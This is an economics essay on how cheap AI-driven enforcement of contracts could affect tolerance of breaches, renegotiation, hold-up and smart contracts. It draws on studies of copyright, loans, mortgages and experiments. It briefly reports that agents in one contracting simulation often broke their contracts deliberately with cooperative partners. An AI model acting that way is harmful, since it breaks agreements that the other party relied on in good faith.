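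Copyright owners tolerate breaches on a much larger scale. Wu (2008) uses the term *Tolerated Use*, also the paper's title, for technically infringing uses of copyrighted work that owners let pass. He describes an emerging "opt-in" system, in which the owner decides afterwards whether to object.

Copyright owners don't always know at first whether they want to enforce their rights. In Slate's *Tolerated Use* (2007), Wu describes a comic rock band that made a music video entirely from clips of the *Die Hard* films. The legal department at 20th Century Fox had YouTube take it down. The marketing department then offered to pay the band to put it back up, because the video was good publicity. NBC likewise began by demanding that YouTube remove its clips and later supplied clips itself. The media company Viacom instead sued YouTube for more than $1 billion. Wu thought Viacom could "lose by winning"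 if YouTube blocked its shows and kept its competitors' shows up.

Macaulay had found a similar split inside manufacturing firms. Salespeople opposed holding customers to the letter of a contract, while treasurers, controllers and auditors leaned towards it. How strictly an AI agent enforces a contract may therefore depend a good deal on which department writes its instructions.

### When a claim is worth making

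Suppose a supplier breaches a contract and the buyer has a valid claim for $5,000. Dealing with this supplier earns the buyer $3,000 a quarter, and each quarter there is a 90% chance that the relationship continues into the next. The buyer can expect $2,700 from the next quarter, $2,430 from the one after that, and so on. Ignoring interest, the future of the relationship is worth

3,000 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = $27,000.

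Let *d* be the chance that claiming drives the supplier away, on top of the ordinary risk that the relationship ends. Claiming brings in $5,000 and costs $27,000 × *d* on average, so it pays only if *d* is below 5,000/27,000, or about 18.5%.

The threshold depends heavily on how long the buyer expects the relationship to last:

| Chance of continuing each quarter | Value of the future | Claiming $5,000 pays if *d* is below |
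|---|---|---|
| 95% | $57,000 | 8.8% |
| 90% | $27,000 | 18.5% |
| 80% | $12,000 | 41.7% |
| 50% | $3,000 | any level |

The last row is Bernstein's end game. When the relationship is probably over anyway, the buyer has little to lose by claiming.

A claim can also damage a relationship without ending it at once. If it permanently lowers the chance that the relationship continues each quarter from 90% to 88%, the relationship's future value falls from $27,000 to $22,000, a loss that cancels out the whole claim.

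If the buyer had to pay a lawyer $4,000 to pursue the claim, it would gain only $1,000, so it would claim only if *d* were below 3.7%. An AI agent that did the same work for almost nothing would raise that threshold to 18.5%. The buyer would then start making claims when the risk fell between those two figures, but it would still tolerate breaches when the risk was higher.

An agent told to collect every sum due would ignore *d*. An agent serving the buyer's long-run interest would often waive the sum, but it would need to estimate *d*, which no contract states. A purchasing manager who has known the supplier for ten years may have a better estimate than the agent.

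The risk *d* could also fall if every buyer's software billed for every late pallet, because suppliers might stop taking offence. Buyers could then claim without losing the relationship. But they would lose the chance to do a supplier a favour that it might later return, and suppliers would presumably raise prices to cover the charges.

A lender's own finances can affect how it uses its rights when a borrower breaches a loan agreement. Business loans usually come with covenants, conditions such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. A breach lets the lender demand early repayment or better terms, and lenders often set the limits tightly to get an early warning of trouble. *The Loan Covenant Channel* (Chodorow-Reich and Falato, 2022) found that borrowers breached a covenant on roughly a third of the loans in its American data during 2008 and 2009. Lenders in worse financial health were more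 likely to respond to a breach by cutting the amount they would lend.

### How better contracts can weaken trust

So far, tolerance seems fairly safe if the agent has good instructions and the authority to waive. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, identified a problem that would remain even then. In their model, employers reward workers partly on objective measures, such as output, and partly on the employer's own judgment. A court can enforce a bonus tied to output, but a bonus based on judgment is a relational contract, which the employer honours only because it values the workers' future cooperation.

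The mechanism works between firms too. Suppose a buyer has made an unwritten promise to pay its supplier a $4,500 bonus each quarter for helping with rush orders. The buyer earns $3,000 a quarter after paying the bonus. If it ever refuses to pay, the supplier will stop making special efforts and the two firms will deal strictly by the written contract, which would earn the buyer $1,000 a quarter.

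Breaking the promise saves the buyer $4,500 now and costs it $2,000 in each later quarter that the firms still trade. If trade has a 90% chance of continuing each quarter, the expected later losses are 9 × $2,000 = $18,000, so the buyer keeps its promise.

Suppose better software now makes the written contract easier to enforce, so that following it to the letter would earn the buyer $2,700 a quarter. Losing the supplier's trust would then cost the buyer only $300 a quarter, or $2,700 in total, so the buyer does better by refusing to pay the bonus. A supplier that can foresee this won't rely on the promise. Better enforcement therefore leaves the buyer earning $2,700 a quarter instead of $3,000.

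In general, let *R* be what the buyer earns each quarter with trust, *F* what it would earn by falling back on the written contract, and *T* what it could save by breaking its promise once. It keeps the promise if

*T* ≤ 9(*R* − *F*).

The danger comes from a rise in *F*, the fallback. According to Baker and colleagues, if objective measures come close enough to perfect, no informal contract can survive, even one that would otherwise have produced the best possible result.

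Better enforcement can also support trust. If the software had also raised the buyer's earnings under cooperation to $3,500, losing trust would cost 9 × $800 = $7,200, and the buyer would pay the bonus. Baker and colleagues show that more accurate measures can lead a firm to rely more on judgment, because they make the continuing relationship more valuable, which reduces the temptation to break promises.

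The effect of better enforcement depends largely on what the parties would do after falling out. If the written contract would lose money on its own, they would stop dealing and earn nothing from each other. Some improvement in enforcement would then make cooperation more profitable without making betrayal more attractive. Baker and colleagues found such cases, in which neither a formal nor an informal contract was profitable alone but the two together were.

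The threat is therefore greatest where formal enforcement is good enough to fall back on but still misses something important. AI agents could easily produce that situation, because they can check dates, quantities and invoices cheaply but have more trouble measuring whether a supplier did its best in an emergency. Giving an agent permission to waive doesn't remove the threat, which depends on what the parties would earn without trust. Finding out how common the problem would be requires empirical evidence from outside the model.

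### Does strict control make people less cooperative?

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested a more psychological version of this worry in experiments. One player, the worker, had 120 points and could give some to another, the employer, who received two points for each one given. The employer could first require a minimum contribution or leave the choice to the worker. When the employer could require at least 10 points, workers gave about 17.5 on average if the employer did so and about 23 if not. The minimum stopped the most selfish workers from giving nothing, but many others gave less than they would have without it.

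Workers seemed to react more to distrust than to the minimum itself. They gave more when the rules of the experiment, rather than the employer, set the same minimum. Monitoring might therefore cause less resentment when every firm in a trade uses it by default than when a firm adopts it for a particular supplier.

The effect is also less dependable than the original result suggests. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the experiment four times with 476 people. Control again made some people less generous, but the loss usually didn't outweigh what the employer gained from the minimum.

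*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a field study in which six Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt some obligation to the teachers before, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. The fine was small, however, and a large enough one would presumably have made parents punctual. The study gives firms a reason to be careful about automating small charges against people who mostly cooperate anyway, but it doesn't show that strict enforcement generally backfires.

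### Tolerance in the hands of the stronger party

A party that can enforce a term or ignore it has power over the other side. For example, an employer whose contracts forbid personal phone calls at work might overlook calls by everyone except a worker who has complained about safety. The rule then becomes a way to punish complaints. The other workers know they are breaking the rule too, so they may keep quiet about safety.

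Copyright owners also leave some of their rights unenforced. Wu reports that a leading Harry Potter fan site operated, in its organiser's words, "at the grace of" J.K. Rowling and the film company. The company's lawyers left that site alone but ordered erotic fan sites to shut down. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig asked Wu why anyone should put up with such a system when the law could declare harmless fan sites legal. Wu largely agreed. He defended tolerance only as a second-best solution, because media companies lobby effectively for broad copyright laws and fans don't.

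Lessig's objection also applies to contracts. If a term is so broad that the party entitled to enforce it rarely wants to, a narrower term would give the other side the same freedom without making it depend on goodwill. Perfect enforcement might encourage such changes, since a firm that had to enforce every term would have to deal with the problems the bad ones cause. But this works best where both sides have some bargaining power. Macaulay found that car manufacturers wrote their suppliers' contracts to leave the suppliers with minimal legal rights, if any.

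Legal rules can restrain selective enforcement too. The Code's rules on repeated leniency protect a supplier when a customer who has accepted late deliveries for years suddenly sues over them. The cotton tribunals gave less of this protection, though their short deadlines for bringing claims limited how far back a buyer's claims could reach. A rule that turns past tolerance into a right protects the weaker party from sudden enforcement, but it also gives the stronger party a reason to be less tolerant from the start.

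Removing tolerance altogether can be worse for people with little money. Levy points out that they often rely on the cost of enforcement as a "buffer". Some lenders to American car buyers with bad credit have installed devices that disable the car remotely as soon as a payment is late. Previously, a lender had to send someone to repossess the car, so a borrower a few days behind usually had time to catch up. The lender's right may be much the same, but the borrower can now lose the use of the car, and perhaps the means of getting to work, within minutes.

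Car rental has become a test of whether customers will accept stricter enforcement. In 2025, Hertz began installing scanners at American airports that photograph each car as it leaves and returns, and AI software compares the images. Employees used to check the cars themselves, and they often missed or ignored small scuffs. In June 2025, the car news site The Drive reported that Hertz had billed a customer in Atlanta $440 for a one-inch scuff on a wheel, made up of $250 for the repair and $190 in fees. Hertz offered a small discount for quick payment, and the customer had trouble reaching a person who could discuss the charge.

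Hertz replied that the scans make damage claims more transparent and precise, and that fewer than 3% of scanned cars showed damage it would bill for. Scanning can also protect customers, because a picture taken at pick-up can prove that a dent was already there. The complaints still reached Congress, and in August 2025 Representative Nancy Mace wrote to Hertz to ask how it used the system.

The waiver arithmetic helps explain why a rental company might be stricter than a cotton merchant. Suppose a customer brings in $60 of profit a year and has an 80% chance of returning each year. That customer's future business is worth 60 × 0.8 / 0.2 = $240, so a charge that brings in more than that is profitable even if the customer never comes back. The company's reputation among other customers may restrain it, but that isn't reflected in any single rental agreement. The company could still choose not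 to bill for small scuffs, but customers can't easily make it waive those charges, and few compare damage policies when they book.

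## Renegotiation: when changing the deal helps and when it harms

A system that enforces contracts perfectly can enforce new terms as readily as old ones, so it need not stop people from renegotiating. But the freedom to renegotiate isn't always worth having. It lets people escape terms that no longer suit them, but it can also discourage them from investing in a relationship. People have some protection against this, apparently because they judge fairness by the original deal. AI agents in an October 2026 experiment showed no sign of judging fairness this way.

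### Why parties change a deal

Suppose the glassworks with the broken furnace could still deliver on Monday by buying jars from a competitor for an extra $900. Waiting until Wednesday would cost the jam maker $600. Wednesday delivery at a discount between $600 and $900 would leave both firms better off than Monday delivery, much like the payment for a release in the machine example. The strict date still determines who pays, because the glassworks would have owed no discount if the contract had allowed Wednesday delivery.

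Companies and their lenders routinely change their deals. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed 1,000 loan agreements between financial institutions and American public companies. The parties changed the amount, interest rate or maturity of 75% of the loans before they were due, and of over 90% of the loans longer than a year. The average loan was originally for 3.3 years, and the average renegotiation moved the end date by 2.1 years.

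Few of these borrowers were in trouble. Fewer than 18% of the renegotiations were even indirectly linked to a breached covenant or a missed payment. More often, the borrower's finances had improved since signing, or it had found cheaper credit elsewhere. Roberts and Sufi recorded only the first renegotiation of each loan, but Roberts, in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, found that the parties to a typical bank loan renegotiate it five times, or about every nine months.

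Smaller borrowers have less flexibility. *Debt flexibility* (Bidder, Crouzet and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,000 loans made by the largest American banks between 2012 and 2023. Banks and borrowers modified 42% of them at least once. They modified more than half of syndicated loans, which several lenders make together, but only 37% of single-bank loans, even though the borrower has just one lender to persuade.

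Bidder and colleagues attribute much of this gap to monitoring. Syndicated borrowers go through more audits and send their lenders more financial updates, and modifications tend to follow these checks. Monitoring a small loan costs about as much as monitoring a large one, so it is worthwhile mainly for large loans. Differences in loan size explain about half of the gap.

Better detection may therefore increase this kind of slack. A lender that knows how a borrower is doing can adjust the loan, and AI agents might make such monitoring affordable for small loans. But the adjustments won't always help the borrower. When a bank downgraded its rating of a borrower with a syndicated loan, the interest rate became more likely to change.

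Automatic consequences can also affect who has to ask for a change. Some loans include a pricing grid, which raises the interest rate when the borrower's cash flow falls. The borrower then has to ask for relief, whereas without a grid the lender would have to ask for a higher rate. Roberts and Sufi found that loans with a cash-flow grid were more likely to be renegotiated after a given change in cash flow, so strict terms and frequent amendments can go together.

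### The hold-up problem

Renegotiation is harmful when one party has to spend money before the final price is settled. *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) reports an experiment on such a case with 960 participants.

In their game, a seller has a product worth 10 to one buyer and nothing to anyone else. Adapting it to the buyer's needs costs the seller 8 and raises its value to the buyer by 12, to 22, for a net gain of 4. Whether the seller adapts it depends on what the seller expects to happen next. Game theorists work this out by backward induction, reasoning from the last decision back to the first.

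Suppose there is no contract and the buyer can make a single, final offer after the seller has decided whether to adapt. A seller that adapted can't recover the 8 it spent, so it will accept any positive price, and the buyer offers 1. A seller that didn't adapt would get the same offer, so adapting lowers the seller's payoff from 1 to 1 − 8 = −7. In what is called the hold-up problem, the seller foresees this and doesn't adapt, so nobody gets the gain of 4.

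The investment can fail even if the buyer is less greedy. If the two always split the product's value evenly, the price would be 5 without adaptation and 11 with it, so the seller would spend 8 to receive only 6 more. The seller would need more than two-thirds of the added value for adapting to be worthwhile.

An option can solve the problem. Suppose the buyer may buy at 15 but doesn't have to, and no sale can take place if it declines. The buyer will pay 15 for a product worth 22 but not for one worth 10. Adapting therefore secures the sale, and the seller earns 15 − 8 = 7 instead of nothing. The buyer also earns 22 − 15 = 7.

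Now suppose the buyer may let the option lapse and then make a new offer. Once the seller has adapted, the buyer can decline to pay 15 and offer 1 instead, and the seller will again accept. The option no longer protects the seller, so the seller doesn't adapt.

The buyer can also lose from this freedom. Under a firm option at a price of 11, the seller would earn 3 and the buyer 11. Without the investment, the seller sells the unadapted product for 1 and the buyer gains 9. Both would do better if the buyer could credibly promise not to renegotiate.

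A contract could avoid this by setting one price for an adapted product and another for an unadapted one. Such a contract is unenforceable in the game because, by assumption, no court can tell the two products apart. Software that could prove the seller had adapted the product would remove that obstacle, so better detection could sometimes prevent hold-up. But the software would have to determine whether the product suited the buyer, which is harder than logging a delivery date.

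### Which investments a contract can protect

Economists have long disagreed about how serious hold-up is when people can write contracts. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Moore and Hart (1988) asked how far parties could fill the gaps in a contract by agreeing in advance how to revise the price. They found severe limits, because the parties can always cancel the contract and negotiate a new one.

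Renegotiation is less of a problem when an investment benefits the party that makes it. Edlin and Reichelstein, in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, show that a simple contract for a fixed quantity at a fixed price can lead a seller to invest the right amount in lowering its own production costs, even though the parties renegotiate freely later.

Suppose the investment saves the seller $1 per unit, and the contract is for 100 units. The firms later learn that they should trade either 140 units or 60, each equally likely. They then renegotiate the quantity and split the gains evenly.

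If they trade 140 units, the investment saves $140. The seller keeps the whole saving on the 100 units in the contract but only half on the other 40, because it has to bargain over those, so its return is $120. Edlin and Reichelstein call the $20 it loses a "holdup tax".

If they trade 60 units, the investment saves only $60. But the seller had a right to deliver 100 units, and its lower costs make that right more valuable, so it can demand more for accepting a smaller order. This raises its return to $80, and the extra $20 is a "breach subsidy". On average the seller gets $100, which equals the investment's average savings, so it has the right incentive to invest.

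This works only if the seller could credibly insist on delivering the 100 units. Edlin and Reichelstein note that if neither side would actually sue, the contract no longer affects the bargaining and hold-up may return. An AI agent that could bring claims cheaply would make the threat to sue more credible. They also found that when both parties have to invest, specific performance can give both the right incentives under some further conditions, whereas expectation damages generally can't. Strict enforcement of delivery can therefore improve incentives to invest, but it also risks sending goods to the wrong buyer.

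The adaptation in the experiment is a harder case because it benefits the other party. If talks break down, a seller that has cut its own costs still benefits, but a seller that has improved the product for the buyer does not. Hausch and Che (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, proved that for investments of this kind, parties who can't commit not to renegotiate can do no better with a contract than without one.

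### People and AI agents in the same game

In the experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, 41.5% of pairs invested without any contract, though in theory selfish players shouldn't have invested at all. An option contract that could be renegotiated raised the share to 67.2%, though in theory it should have made no difference. One that could not be renegotiated raised it to 90.9%.

In October 2026, *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* compared these results with the behaviour of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers presented the game as a series of business deals, with amounts in thousands of dollars. They instructed each agent to maximise its own side's profit and told it that the two sides would never meet again.

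| Terms | Selfish players should invest | Pairs of people that invested | Pairs of AI agents that invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | No | 22 of 53 (41.5%) | 0 of 288 |
| Automatic sale at 15 | No | 15 of 64 (23.4%) | 0 of 288 |
| Option at 15, open to renegotiation | No | 43 of 64 (67.2%) | 0 of 288 |
| Option at 15, no renegotiation | Yes | 50 of 55 (90.9%) | 288 of 288 |

The automatic sale fails for a different reason from the renegotiable option. The seller receives 15 whether or not it adapts, so it has no reason to spend the 8, and enforcing the contract perfectly doesn't change that. The AI buyers anticipated this and refused to sign.

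Under the renegotiable option, one AI seller declined to adapt the product because the buyer would do better by "declining the option and offering about 0, which I would accept". The seller was right about the buyers. When AI buyers were asked separately what they would pay for an adapted product worth $22,000, none offered more than $1,000.

To check whether the agents were just repeating a textbook answer about options, the researchers lowered the option price in some games until the buyer would want even an unadapted product. Adapting was then a waste of money, and all 48 sellers in those games declined to do it. In another test, the researchers removed the instruction to maximise profit, and the agents invested in the same situations as before.

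The comparison with people is limited because the human results come from a separate laboratory study with different instructions and real payments, and the main AI results come from only two models. The rules also excluded future dealings, which often give business partners a reason to behave well.

Repeated dealings can change the theoretical result too. According to *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Holdup Problem*, a fixed-price contract that would be worthless in a single deal can support more investment when the parties combine it with an informal understanding. In other cases, they do better with no written contract. The AI experiment is therefore most relevant to agents that trade once with strangers, and much less relevant to two firms whose agents deal with each other every week.

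### Contracts as reference points

Ordinary fairness could explain why some people invested without a contract, since a seller might trust the buyer to share the gain. But it doesn't easily explain why a renegotiable option helped, because the buyer can name a price in both cases and a fair-minded buyer should offer the same amount.

Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the answer may lie in an idea Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed in 2008, that a contract acts as a reference point, shaping what each side feels entitled to. A seller who has signed an option at 15 may be outraged by an offer of 1 and refuse it, which would cost the seller 1 and the buyer 21. A buyer who fears this will offer more, and a seller who expects an offer of 10 has reason to adapt, since 10 − 8 = 2 is more than the 1 it would get otherwise.

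Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, tested whether a contract still has this effect when it is very easy to revise. In their experiment, the buyer could change the agreed price without asking the seller. An unhappy seller could retaliate by delivering low quality, which cost the seller 5 and the buyer 40.

When costs were low and the contract had a fixed price, sellers delivered low quality only about 6% of the time, but this rose to 52% when the buyer had cut the agreed price to keep more of the gain. Sellers were much more forgiving when their costs had jumped and the buyer raised the price so that the trade could go ahead, delivering low quality 15% of the time. Buyers seemed to understand the difference, because they cut a fixed price only 4% of the time when costs were low.

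*Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012) also found that an initial contract had a large effect on how people renegotiated. The evidence that people care about the original deal is therefore fairly strong, although all of it comes from laboratory experiments.

Fehr and colleagues also compared fixed prices with flexible contracts, in which the buyer later chose a price from an agreed range. When the contracts could be revised, buyers earned more with fixed prices. A seller with a fixed price didn't hope for more in normal times, and the buyer could still raise the price in an emergency. Bernstein's cotton merchants similarly wrote strict contracts and adjusted them as they went along.

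This arrangement depends on a willingness to reject insulting offers even at a loss, which the AI agents lacked. Every game with a renegotiable option ended in a sale, usually at a price of 0 or 1, so the buyers had no reason to fear a refusal. A company could instruct its agent to reject such offers, but that would protect its investment only if the other side's agent knew about the instruction and believed it.

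### Mortgages and public contracts

Evidence from home loans shows that parties may refuse to renegotiate even when a change seems to benefit both sides. During the American mortgage crisis that began in 2007, many people wondered why lenders foreclosed on homes instead of reducing borrowers' payments. One suspected cause was securitisation, in which lenders pool mortgages and sell the right to the payments to many investors. A separate company, called a servicer, then deals with the borrowers.

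Piskorski, Seru and Vig (2010), in *Securitization and Distressed Loan Renegotiation*, found that foreclosure rates on seriously overdue loans were 3 to 7 percentage points lower for loans kept by a bank than for securitised loans. This suggests that dividing a loan among many investors made renegotiation harder.

Adelino, Gerardi and Willen (2013) disagreed in *Why Don't Lenders Renegotiate More Home Mortgages?* They found that servicers reduced the payments on only about 3% of seriously overdue loans, and that the share was similarly small for loans that banks had kept. They argued that lenders often had good financial reasons to refuse, because some borrowers would catch up without help and others would default again after getting it.

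A lender can do better by refusing to reduce a debt, even when foreclosure would bring in less than the reduced debt. Suppose a borrower owes $200,000, a foreclosure would bring the lender $120,000, and the lender could instead reduce the debt to $150,000. If there is a 30% chance that the borrower will catch up without help, refusing is worth 0.3 × 200,000 + 0.7 × 120,000 = $144,000 on average. If 40% of borrowers with reduced debts default again, and a late foreclosure brings in only $110,000, agreeing is worth 0.6 × 150,000 + 0.4 × 110,000 = $134,000.

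One study measured foreclosures and the other measured reduced payments, so both could be right. Easier negotiation would help with the coordination problem in the first study, but it wouldn't change a lender's mind in the example above. AI might help more by predicting which borrowers need relief, since the lender loses money mainly by helping the wrong ones.

Public contracts have the opposite problem, because governments may renegotiate too readily. Suppose one firm can build a power plant for 100 and another for 110, but the second has political connections and expects to get an extra 25 by renegotiating later. It can win the contract by bidding just under 100, and the public ends up paying nearly 125. If the government could not renegotiate, the first firm would win with a bid just under 110.

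*Contract Enforcement and Productive Efficiency* (Ryan, 2020) studied auctions for India's largest power projects. Bidders could protect themselves against rising coal costs by linking their prices to the cost of coal. Politically connected firms made less use of this protection, which gave them a reason to ask for more money when costs rose. Ryan estimated that under strict enforcement, bids would rise to cover costs, but profit margins would fall and cheaper producers would win more of the contracts.

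*The Cost of Contract Renegotiation* (Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort, 2013) examines contracts between French cities and the companies that run their public transport. It estimates that firmer commitment to the original terms would bring significant gains, though mostly to the operators. Both studies use economic models to estimate what would have happened under strict enforcement, so the exact effects are uncertain. They still give reason not to treat every relaxation of a contract as valuable slack.

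### If bargaining cost almost nothing

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) predict that AI agents will dramatically lower the costs of searching, negotiating and contracting. Agents could then renegotiate a bad term within seconds, but Shahidi and colleagues don't claim that rigid terms would therefore cease to matter. They also expect agents to create some new difficulties, such as congested markets.

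The hold-up problem is a good reason to doubt the conclusion, because it arises even when renegotiation costs nothing, as Edlin and Reichelstein assume. Cheap bargaining can even make it worse. In the option example, a buyer that lets the option lapse saves 14 by paying 1 instead of 15. If reopening the deal cost the buyer more than 14 in lawyers and delay, it would use the option, and the seller could safely adapt. An AI agent that reopened the deal for free would remove that protection.

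Agents could reduce the need for renegotiation by planning for more events in advance, since they would make drafting easier too. So far they haven't been good at it. In ContractSim, the simulation in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, an agent for a caterer and an agent for its customer negotiated in ordinary language. They knew that ingredient prices might change, food might spoil and deliveries might go missing. The agents reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations, but they didn't add clauses for such events, such as one letting the caterer make up a shortfall the following week, unless the researchers prompted them to.

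The deals were good when little could go wrong. In one of the two most unpredictable settings, only three of the nine pairings of models reached deals that, on average, benefited both sides. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them did better. When prompted to plan for problems, the agents wrote more clauses, but these did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to keep.

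Difficult terms also didn't explain why the agents so often broke contracts with cooperative partners, since they did so at similar rates even when the contracts were easy to fulfil. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed about 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% of the suppliers'. ContractSim doesn't allow renegotiation, so it can't show whether agents would have repaired their poor contracts later.

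Private information can also block a useful change, even when negotiating is easy. Suppose the jam maker would lose $300 from a delay, and the glassworks would save either $400 or $1,000. Only the glassworks knows which, and the jam maker thinks both are equally likely. If the jam maker asks for just under $400, the glassworks will always agree, and the jam maker gains about $100. If it asks for just under $1,000, the glassworks will agree half the time, and the jam maker gains about $350 on average. A profit-seeking agent will ask for the larger sum, so half the time the firms miss a change that would have helped them both.

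The glassworks could say that it would save only $400, but it would say that in either case. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* notes that this incentive to hide information generally keeps self-interested negotiators from reaching fully efficient deals. AI agents could overcome this problem if they could prove what they knew, perhaps by opening their records to a neutral system, but a firm that benefits from secrecy may not agree to that.

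Renegotiation is also harder when a deal has many parties. A major change to a syndicated loan often needs the consent of every lender. If each of ten lenders is 95% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all ten agree is only about 60%. Any of them may also hold out for a better share. Agents could collect the votes faster, but they wouldn't remove the temptation to hold out. The problem seems manageable among banks, since Bidder and colleagues found that having more creditors made modifications only slightly less likely. It may be worse among thousands of investors with no lead bank to organise them.

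Finally, a party may refuse a change that would help it today because others would then expect the same treatment. A lender that readily grants relief will get requests from borrowers who could have paid, and a government that rescues one contractor will attract low bids from others. An AI agent that looks after its owner's long-run interest might therefore turn down many reasonable requests. The owner might even want to forbid it to renegotiate at all. But a promise never to renegotiate is hard to make believable, because the two parties can later agree to drop it, unless they have put the deal into code that neither can change.

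## Smart contracts: agreements that carry themselves out

Smart contracts come close to perfect enforcement because a breach triggers its consequence without anyone deciding to impose it. But they are strict only about what their code can detect and control, and their designers often give someone the power to stop or change them. They mainly remove the slack that comes from inattention. Some of their strictness is useful because it can persuade people to lend or invest when they otherwise wouldn't.

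### A car that locks itself

The computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed smart contracts in the 1990s, years before blockchains existed. His simplest example was a vending machine, which takes coins and releases a drink without the buyer and the owner having to trust each other. In 1997 he imagined a car bought on credit whose digital key would stop working if the buyer fell behind, giving control of the car to the bank. He wanted exceptions for hardship, and he thought it would be "rude" to shut off a car going 75 miles an hour on the freeway.

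Sklaroff describes a modern version in which Bob leases a car to Alice. Suppose the rent is $300 a month and the deposit is $900, both in a digital currency tied to the dollar. Bob puts the program on a blockchain, a record that many computers copy and update together, so no single computer can alter the program or stop it from running. The program has its own account. Nobody has a password to it, and money can leave it only in the ways the code allows. Alice sends in her deposit, and Bob fits the car with a lock that checks the blockchain before the engine will start.

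The program also needs facts. It can check whether $300 has reached its account, because the payment is on the same blockchain. To check whether the car has a dent, it needs an oracle, a service that puts information from the outside world onto the blockchain. The program also runs only when somebody sends it a message, so Bob's computer or a paid service has to prompt it on the due date.

If the $300 has arrived by then, the program forwards it to Bob and Alice's key keeps working. If it hasn't, the program marks the lease as overdue, and the car won't start until she pays. When the lease ends, the program returns the deposit, minus anything the oracle reports she owes. Sklaroff adds that the program could also give a bank a working key to repossess the car, or hold off while the car is moving.

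How much of the lease the code can enforce depends on the term:

| Term of the lease | What the program can do |
|---|---|
| Pay $300 by the first of the month | Check the payment itself |
| No driving while rent is overdue | Lock the car, unless Alice replaces the lock |
| At most 1,000 miles a month | Act on the odometer's report, accurate or not |
| Return the car in good condition | Act on the verdict of whoever the parties have chosen to judge |
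| Pay for all damage | Take the $900 deposit and nothing more |

The last row shows a serious limit. If Alice wrecks a car worth $12,000, the program can give Bob only $900, and he has to pursue her for the other $11,100 in the ordinary way. He could protect himself against unpaid rent by making her deposit the whole year's $3,600 in advance, but many people who lease cars don't have that much to spare. Guaranteeing payment requires somebody to tie up money they could have used for something else.

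### The flexibility that code removes

Sklaroff argues that smart contracts lose two kinds of flexibility that ordinary contracts have, one in language and one in enforcement. Parties to an ordinary contract can leave a term general and rely on the customs of their trade to fill it in, whereas code needs a defined result for every case. The parties can also change their arrangement informally or decide which breaches to pursue.

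He traces these losses to three features of the technology. Automation requires fully defined terms, decentralisation makes performance depend on third-party verification, and anonymity removes the commercial context that would help explain the terms. The losses are greatest where conditions are uncertain or change often.

Sklaroff compares smart contracts with electronic data interchange, a system from the 1970s that let firms' computers exchange information about their transactions. Enthusiasts expected it to replace paper contracts, but people kept making the decisions, and the system lowered some costs without taking away their flexibility. He objects that smart contracts leave no room for people to make those decisions.

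He may overstate the loss in enforcement. Suppose Alice loses her job and Bob wants to give her an extra month. He can send the $300 to the program himself, if it accepts payments from anyone. The program will forward the money back to him, and the car will start. Forgiving the debt this way costs him only the usual transaction fee.

But Bob has to notice and act in time. A late payment under a paper lease has no effect until he does something, whereas the smart contract locks the car unless he does something. He can still choose to be lenient, but customers no longer get the leniency that came from his not checking his account. An owner with 5,000 cars would be unlikely to intervene for each customer, though an AI agent with the authority to do so could.

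### What courts can do afterwards

In *Contracts Ex Machina* (2017), the legal scholars Kevin Werbach and Nicolas Cornell doubted that code could replace contract law. They argued that the law serves mainly to resolve grievances after the fact, and that people will have grievances however reliably a program runs. A court may be unable to stop the program, but it can order Bob to repay Alice if the oracle was wrong or if he threatened her into signing.

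This reply is convincing but incomplete, because the code changes who has to sue. Suppose Bob claims $600 for extra mileage, Alice thinks the odometer is faulty, and a lawsuit would cost either of them $1,000. Under a paper lease with no deposit, Bob sends a bill, Alice refuses to pay, and he gives up because suing isn't worth it. Under the smart contract, Bob already has the $600, so Alice would have to sue, and she gives up for the same reason. The expense of going to court now protects him instead of her. AI agents that made claims cheaper to bring would therefore help Alice more than Bob here.

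She also has to know whom to sue, which is difficult if she knows the other party only by an account number.

A Singapore case tested how courts treat automated deals that go wrong. B2C2, a trading firm, used a digital currency exchange run by Quoine. If B2C2's software couldn't find enough other orders to work out a normal price, it would offer ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, at 10 bitcoin each. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine removed most orders from the market. Quoine's system then forced some customers who had traded on credit to buy ether at whatever price was available. B2C2 sold them about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the usual rate would have brought it about 12 bitcoin.

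Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its own terms said completed orders were irreversible, and B2C2 sued. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held Quoine liable for breach of contract. Courts sometimes cancel a deal if one side knew the other was making a mistake, but here two computer systems had made the deals. The majority therefore considered what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the software, and found that he had not set out to exploit such a mistake. One judge dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

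Quoine could reverse these trades only because they ran on its own computers. The decision supports Werbach and Cornell's view that courts have the final say, but it also shows that judges can use that power to uphold a strange automated result. The trial court had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, which had risen sharply in price, and left B2C2 to claim damages instead.

### How a community undid its own code

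In 2016 the users of Ethereum reversed a smart contract's result without going to court. The contract ran The DAO, an investment fund with no managers. Investors put in ether worth about $150 million and were supposed to vote on which projects to fund. Under the fund's terms, the code took priority over any plain-language explanation of it.

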